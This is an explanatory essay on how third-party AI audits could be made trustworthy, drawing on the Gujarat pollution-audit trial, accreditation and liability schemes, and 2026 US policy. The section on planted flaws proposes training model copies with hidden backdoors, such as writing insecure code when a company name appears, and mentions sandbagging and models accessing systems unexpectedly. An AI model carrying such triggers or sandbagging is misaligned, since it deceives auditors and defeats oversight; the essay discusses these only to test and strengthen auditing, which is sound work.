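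The first grade means the assessor had too little access to judge. This safeguard is useful because it keeps missing evidence from counting as a pass. Canada's questionnaire, by contrast, gives unknown risks the fewest points.

Two of the researchers applied the framework to a large company's tool for tagging business documents and a public agency's system for allocating housing assistance. They interviewed four people at the company and seven at the agency. Six experts also gave their opinions after watching a ten-minute presentation, but nobody outside the research team used the framework to assess a system.

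The interviews did reveal problems. The company's leaders had pushed for the tagging tool because they wanted to show that they were doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that it would work. Its designer said they ended up "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, a staff member who used the system wanted to know how it affected people but had no way to find out.

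The assessment itself had several problems. The same member of staff struggled to answer questions so far from their normal work, and doubted that people who needed housing would understand them at all. Staff turnover had also left gaps in what interviewees knew about earlier stages. One expert found the framework too general, and another thought that mistakes in using it could be "quite severe" for a high-risk system. A third couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to such an assessment.

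Most seriously, the researchers didn't collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation, though the framework requires assessors to do so. The trials therefore tested the interviews much better than the rating of outcomes. The tagging tool was already out of use, and its trial wasn't an independent test because interviews about the tool had helped to shape the scoring guide. The researchers call their evidence exploratory. It supports their claim that the interviews can uncover problems, but they didn't test whether readers would understand the final grade.

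### Does more detail help?

*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the few experiments on how people use an AI assessment. The participants were 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the US public. Each person wrote two emails, each arguing for or against a different AI system. One email was based on a short illustrated card and the other on a full report. The two systems, both invented, were a supermarket checkout that recognises faces and a car park camera that reads number plates.

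People finished faster with the card than with the report, and their emails scored higher, averaging 3.33 out of 5 compared with 2.12. All three groups, including the experts, did better with the card. But some participants found the card too simple for a complex decision.

The card and the report covered the same topics, so the experiment shows the benefit of a shorter and clearer presentation. Two of the researchers graded the emails without knowing which document each writer had used. They gave high marks for arguments about risks, benefits, data and safeguards, which are also the card's main headings. The researchers didn't measure whether people trusted the systems as much as the evidence justified. The card also has a section with certificates and contact details, partly to build readers' trust, so a well-written email could still come from someone who trusted the system too much.

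In an earlier experiment by Bracamonte and colleagues, which Bogucka and colleagues cite, non-experts found long descriptions of AI models harder to understand than a short one, but the short one made the AI seem slightly less trustworthy. If this holds more widely, longer documents could raise readers' confidence while reducing their understanding.

Auditors could write separate versions of a report for different readers. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board, and sometimes to regulators, and publishing a summary of the scope, assurance level and conclusions. The auditor would confirm that the summary was fair. Reuel and colleagues offer separate views of the same results for researchers and policymakers. SecureBio, which made the virology test, publishes its own report next to the developer's so that nobody takes its findings out of context, and issues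 corrections when it finds mistakes.

A summary can still mislead if it omits a limitation that matters to a particular reader. Auditors could test the summary before publication by asking a few intended readers what they think the audit covered. If half of readers would wrongly think that the health chatbot's audit covered Spanish, a test with five people would have a 97% chance of including at least one who made this mistake. But even if 20 people all answered correctly, up to 14% of similar readers might still get it wrong.

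## Who checks the auditors, and does checking work?

A clearly written report is useless if the auditor made up the results to keep a client. The strongest evidence on how to prevent this comes from a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The experiment changed who chose the auditors, who paid them, and whether anybody repeated their measurements.

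### How the Gujarat trial worked

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants that could cause heavy pollution to have an outside audit every year. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the air and waste water, and reports to the state's pollution control board. Before the trial, the board, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

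The trial covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers picked at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, which was enough to do the work properly.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
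- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of these plants, which let the researchers compare the two systems.

### What the re-checks found

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for soot and dust, while the engineers found that 59% did. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to put it just below the limit, where it passes without looking suspiciously clean. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'.

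The first two rows below cover all pollutants together and follow from the researchers' regression results. The last two assume that auditors never reported a violation where there was none. If they sometimes did, both kinds of audit were worse than the figures in the table.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the limit, according to the engineers | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings over the limit, according to the auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
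| Auditors' catch rate | 35% | 86% |
| Passing readings that should have failed | 34% | 8% |

Advance notice probably doesn't explain most of the gap between the auditors' and engineers' results. Plants knew when the auditor was coming, so some may have run cleaner that day, which would make an honest auditor seem dishonest. But plants in the new system also knew the date, and the gap mostly disappeared there.

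In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. When the researchers compared each firm with itself over the whole trial, the share of readings it reported as compliant was 18 percentage points lower at plants in the new system, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants in the new system than at those in the comparison group. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from J-PAL, the research network behind the trial, puts the cut at 28%. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The average reduction also depends heavily on a few very dirty plants in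 the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the effect fell by almost half, though they give reasons to think those readings were real.

The evidence that the new system made auditors more honest is therefore stronger than the evidence on how much it cut pollution. The trial also can't show which of the four parts mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay helped, but the researchers didn't randomise that change. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. For example, a plant could look for a lenient auditor if auditors weren't randomly assigned, and could bribe the one it was given if there were no re-checks.

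In 2015, Gujarat extended random assignment across the state. Software now picks the auditor, so neither the auditors nor officials have a say in who audits whom.

### Why AI is harder

Duflo and colleagues warn that their result may not apply to other industries, and frontier AI differs from Gujarat's factories in ways that matter.

There is no agreed measure of whether a model will deceive its users, and no limit to compare it with. Pollution, by contrast, has units and a legal limit, and two competent engineers with the same equipment should get similar readings. If a second team of AI auditors disagrees with the first, the first may have been careless, the teams may only differ in opinion, or the model may have changed between audits.

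Random re-checks are also less likely to reach an auditor who does few audits. Suppose each audit has an independent 20% chance of being re-checked. An auditor in Gujarat who falsified results at 15 plants, the most that one team could take on in a year, would have a 96% chance of at least one re-check. An auditor with a single AI company as a client would have a 20% chance each year, and would wait five years on average for the first re-check. Frontier audits are so few that an overseer would probably have to re-check most of them.

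Gujarat could also draw its re-checkers from colleges that never audited these plants. AI has few such independent checkers outside government testing institutes. The pollution board also had the power to penalize plants, and in the year before the trial it had cut off the electricity or water of about one in ten. A company would have much less reason to change if accurate reports went to a regulator that couldn't act on them.

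These problems are all less serious for audits of hiring software. An impact ratio is a number, many employers need one, and a second auditor with the raw data could recalculate it in a day or two. New York could assign auditors at random, pay them from a fund that employers contribute to, and re-check a fifth of their work. When state officials re-examined audits the city had reviewed, they found many more potential violations than the city had.

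### Accreditation

Accreditation is official recognition that an auditor is competent and follows certain rules. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors, with several tiers and separate endorsements for specialities. They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving to or from a company they might audit. Some of the co-authors work for organisations that test or certify AI, and could gain from such a programme. A think tank called interface wants the EU's AI Office to accredit a network of evaluators, partly so that developers feel safe sharing confidential information with them.

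Gujarat already accredited its auditors before the trial. Each audit team needed four members with relevant degrees, and the board recertified teams every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certificate for inaccurate reports. With these rules in place, about a third of the readings reported as passing should have failed. The audits might have been worse without the rules, but the rules did little to prevent inaccurate readings while nobody repeated the measurements.

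An overseer also needs a standard to check auditors against. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) surveyed US audit systems in fields such as finance, health and the environment, and found that nearly all had specific standards. An auditor of organic food, for instance, applies a federal definition of "organic". Without such a standard for AI, an accreditation body can check an auditor's degrees and contracts, but will struggle to decide whether "acceptably safe" was the right conclusion.

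### An inspector for auditors

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee US auditors of listed companies. The PCAOB, a private non-profit body, decides who may audit these companies, investigates auditors and fines them. The law still let companies pay their own auditors. Three former heads of the US financial regulator recommended making companies change auditors regularly, but legislators didn't adopt the idea.

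Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. The government would approve this body's standards, and the body could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Until it exists, they want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public assessments of how good the auditors are.

How much such a body could achieve depends on what its inspectors do. If they only read an auditor's files, they can spot skipped tests or conclusions that don't follow, but they can't easily spot what the company never told the auditor. PwC's files on Facebook might have looked orderly because the uneven penalties for app developers weren't in them. In the Gujarat trial, the engineers went back to the chimney and measured again. For AI, this would mean rerunning some of the auditor's tests, searching the company's records independently and interviewing staff the company hadn't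 picked. That would be much more expensive than reading files, but it is closer to what worked in the trial.

Government inspectors can also miss important problems. Raji and colleagues point out that the US standards institute, NIST, tested face-recognition software for years without measuring how accuracy differed between demographic groups. It did so after an outside audit by the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, had raised the issue, and found that Asian and African American people were misidentified up to 100 times as often as White men.

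### Planting flaws on purpose

Catch rates are hard to measure because nobody knows how many flaws an auditor missed. An overseer could estimate them by planting flaws and counting how many the auditor reports. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal of this kind, in which an employer secretly changes something at random and sees whether the inspector reports it. They didn't need to do this in Gujarat because pollution there already varied enough.

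To test AI auditors, a trusted third party could train copies of a model to have hidden flaws, such as writing insecure code whenever a certain company's name appears. It would give auditors a mix of flawed and clean copies without telling them which were which, then measure how often they caught the flaws and how often they raised false alarms on clean copies. It could test auditors' work on company records in the same way, by inserting a forged log or deleting a complaint.

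A small test would give only a rough estimate. If an auditor found 16 of 20 planted flaws, the estimated catch rate would be 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. With 80 found out of 100, the range would narrow to between 71% and 87%. At Brundage and colleagues' estimate for a basic audit, 20 separate audits would cost $6 million to $12 million. Planting all 20 flaws in one system would be cheaper, but an auditor who found the first would start looking for more.

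Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones, because the people who plant them can only use faults they have thought of. Hall and Thompson's test of AI auditors had this weakness, because most of the sandbagging in it was artificial. An auditor who suspects a test will also probably try harder, and auditors have the same problem when they test models. In Gujarat, everyone knew the odds of a re-check but not when one would come. Planted flaws would work best if auditors likewise knew the odds of getting one but not when to expect it.

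Two auditors who work separately can provide a rough estimate of how many flaws they both missed, without any planted flaws. Suppose one finds 20 real flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The first auditor found 10 of the second's 15, which suggests that the first catches about two-thirds of all flaws. If 20 is two-thirds of the total, there are about 30. Together they found 25, so they probably both missed about five. If they use the same methods, though, they will tend to miss the same flaws, and the number missed will be higher than the estimate.

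### Making somebody pay for a bad audit

Courts could hold careless auditors liable for the harm that results. The payouts would have to be large because few mistakes lead to a successful lawsuit. If an auditor saves $200,000 by cutting corners, and one careless audit in 50 ends in a payout, the average payout must exceed $10 million for carelessness to lose money on average. Many AI assessors are small and depend financially on the companies they assess, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*. They couldn't pay such a sum, so the threat of liability might drive them out of the business or make them fill their reports with disclaimers. Larger firms could pay, but might protect themselves by failing any system they had doubts about.

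Several recent proposals would instead reduce a developer's liability if it passes. They rely on "independent verification organisations", private bodies that a government licenses to certify AI developers. Connecticut's pilot scheme may approve up to five of these organisations, whose certificates will help companies in court but not fully protect them. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would choose and pay their own certifiers under most such plans.

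If every company that passes an audit gets a legal benefit, so do companies whose unsafe systems passed by mistake. People harmed by those systems will then find it harder to win compensation. Supporters can reply that companies need some reward for submitting to a demanding audit, which is reasonable if the audit really is demanding.

AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance, so that the insurer judging the risk loses money if it underestimates it. If a policy pays $100 million after a serious accident, an insurer that puts the yearly risk at 2% must charge at least $2 million a year to cover its expected payouts. If it charges that amount and the real risk is 6%, its expected loss is $4 million a year, whereas a certifier that made the same mistake would keep its fee.

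Insurers have a better incentive than auditors, but it has gaps. They have little data on rare AI disasters, and the worst could cost more than any insurer has. They also have no reason to worry about harms that nobody sues over, such as those to job applicants who never learn why software rejected them. Brundage and colleagues note that insurers have asked governments to let them exclude AI risks from policies, and say governments should decide on these requests quickly.

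### Protecting people who test without permission

Some of the best-known discoveries about AI came from journalists and academics no company had hired. A company can't dismiss these people, but it may be able to sue them or close their accounts. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes a workshop where experts called for legal protection for such work. Security researchers already have some protection. At an event that Princeton CITP summarised, Harley Geiger said the law also needs to explicitly cover tests for bias, toxicity and other harmful outputs.

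Broad protection could also shield attackers who call their work research. Brundage and colleagues would therefore protect only people who act in good faith and follow established practice. Such protection would cost far less than an inspectorate, and it may also help to check auditors, because an auditor is less likely to overlook an obvious fault if an outside researcher might soon publish it. But outsiders without access can't test unreleased models or read a company's records.

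### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. The companies promised internal controls, an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to review the findings (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text leaves open the possibility of making the promises law later.

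*AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) lists what Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to. The accord had no dates until the companies met the government's AI task force on 3 December.

| Due by | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engaged an outside auditor, and published a dated plan for technical controls |
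| End of January 2027 | Adopted minimum standards of its own for the controls and, if possible, had independent board members check whether it is keeping its promises |

The controls are partly meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A failure of this kind led to the break-in at Hugging Face.

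The order of the deadlines is a weakness, because companies must hire an auditor a month before they need the standards that the auditor will presumably use. The standards are also internal, so each company may be able to set ones that are easy to meet, as Facebook did with its privacy controls. The board committees are due to meet by the end of January, but Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish. Even a limited audit takes weeks or months, so some boards may review their company's compliance before the auditor has reported anything.

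Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, also objects that the accord doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, and one could even hire the firm that helped design its controls. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial ties and independent reviews of auditors' work.

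Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, and it certified Anthropic, one of the signatories, in 2025. Stricter qualifications would bring Schellman business and keep out some of its competitors. The gaps are still real, but Desai's remedies look weaker, because Gujarat's experience suggests that qualifications achieve little unless someone also repeats the auditor's work.

### State and federal law

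Unlike the accord, California will regulate the auditors themselves. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations. AB 1405 requires a public agency to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out "covered" audits. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) defines covered audits as those that assess controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. Purely voluntary audits, such as those under the accord, therefore seem to fall outside the rule.

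AI Frontiers describes a version of SB 813 that would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits, and reports that the bill failed. Xinhua's summary of the law that Newsom signed mentions no such protection.

Buyers can use a register to identify auditors, but not to judge how good they are. Its most useful feature might be a way to complain about auditors. An earlier version of the registration plan, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, would have let people report an auditor's misconduct. The agency would have kept each report for ten years after the auditor left the register and shared it with other agencies when necessary. Over time, such records could show which auditors keep passing systems that later fail.

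In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which OpenAI supports, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, who would report to federal overseers. This reporting would improve on PwC's arrangement with Facebook, where the regulator had to ask Facebook what the auditor meant. But the developer would still typically choose the verifier. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, an essay on a New York law, argues that rules against conflicts of interest can't make up for this.

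### A standards body run by the industry

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed setting up an industry body to test advanced models before release. The idea goes back to a July 2026 essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which the US securities industry funds to police its own brokers.

One shared body would stop developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor. It could also compare models on the same tests and keep scarce experts together. But each of its few members would provide a large part of its budget. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* asks who would pay for the body and whether it would have guaranteed access to models or need each company's permission. If companies could withhold money or access after a bad result, the body would have much the same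 problem as an auditor they hired. A compulsory levy and a legal right of access would largely solve this problem.

Elon Musk has suggested that AI companies, including Chinese ones, test each other's models. Rivals have the right skills and a strong incentive to find faults. They also have reasons to exaggerate those faults, or to go easy on a competitor that will soon test their own model.

*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, on these plans. She called outside evaluation critical but said that testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". These tools include standards for measurement, a way to tell affected people about failed checks, and a duty to fix what the testers find. The center's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*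 (2026) adds that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most important risks and protect companies more than people. It cites New York's hiring law as an example of rules too narrow to change much.

The Gujarat trial supports Bogen's point about consequences. The plants that cut pollution most had the most to fear from an honest report. The accord, however, contains no penalty for a company whose auditor finds that its controls don't work.

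### The case against heavier oversight

Not all opponents of California's laws object to audits. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, argues that the state is creating its own rules while national and international standards are still developing, and that companies may face different rules in each place. A company that has to satisfy several sets of auditors may spend time on paperwork that it could have spent on safety.

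Cost is a more general objection. A basic frontier audit at $300,000 would take 6% of the budget of a start-up that spends $5 million a year. For a company that spends $10 billion, even a $600,000 audit would take only 0.006%. Desai, who would profit from more audits, also warns that small developers could be priced out. Rules that apply only to the largest developers, like those in the FRONTIER Act, mostly avoid this problem.

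Licensing can protect established auditors in the same way. If a state approves only five verifiers, as Connecticut may, a better one that arrives later could have to wait for a place. The first few would also help define normal practice, and might define it as what they already do.

The shortage of experts is probably the hardest objection to answer. Everyone who inspects auditors could be auditing models instead, and a rushed expansion would fill both jobs with people who can follow a checklist but can't recognise a dangerous result. An overseer could start by thoroughly re-checking a few randomly chosen audits and publishing what it finds.

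Cheap audits don't always save money. The new system in Gujarat paid auditors almost twice the usual price, and the re-checks cost extra. But the old audits had been cheap partly because auditors weren't doing the work. The plants were paying about $480 a year for a document the regulator considered useless for enforcement.
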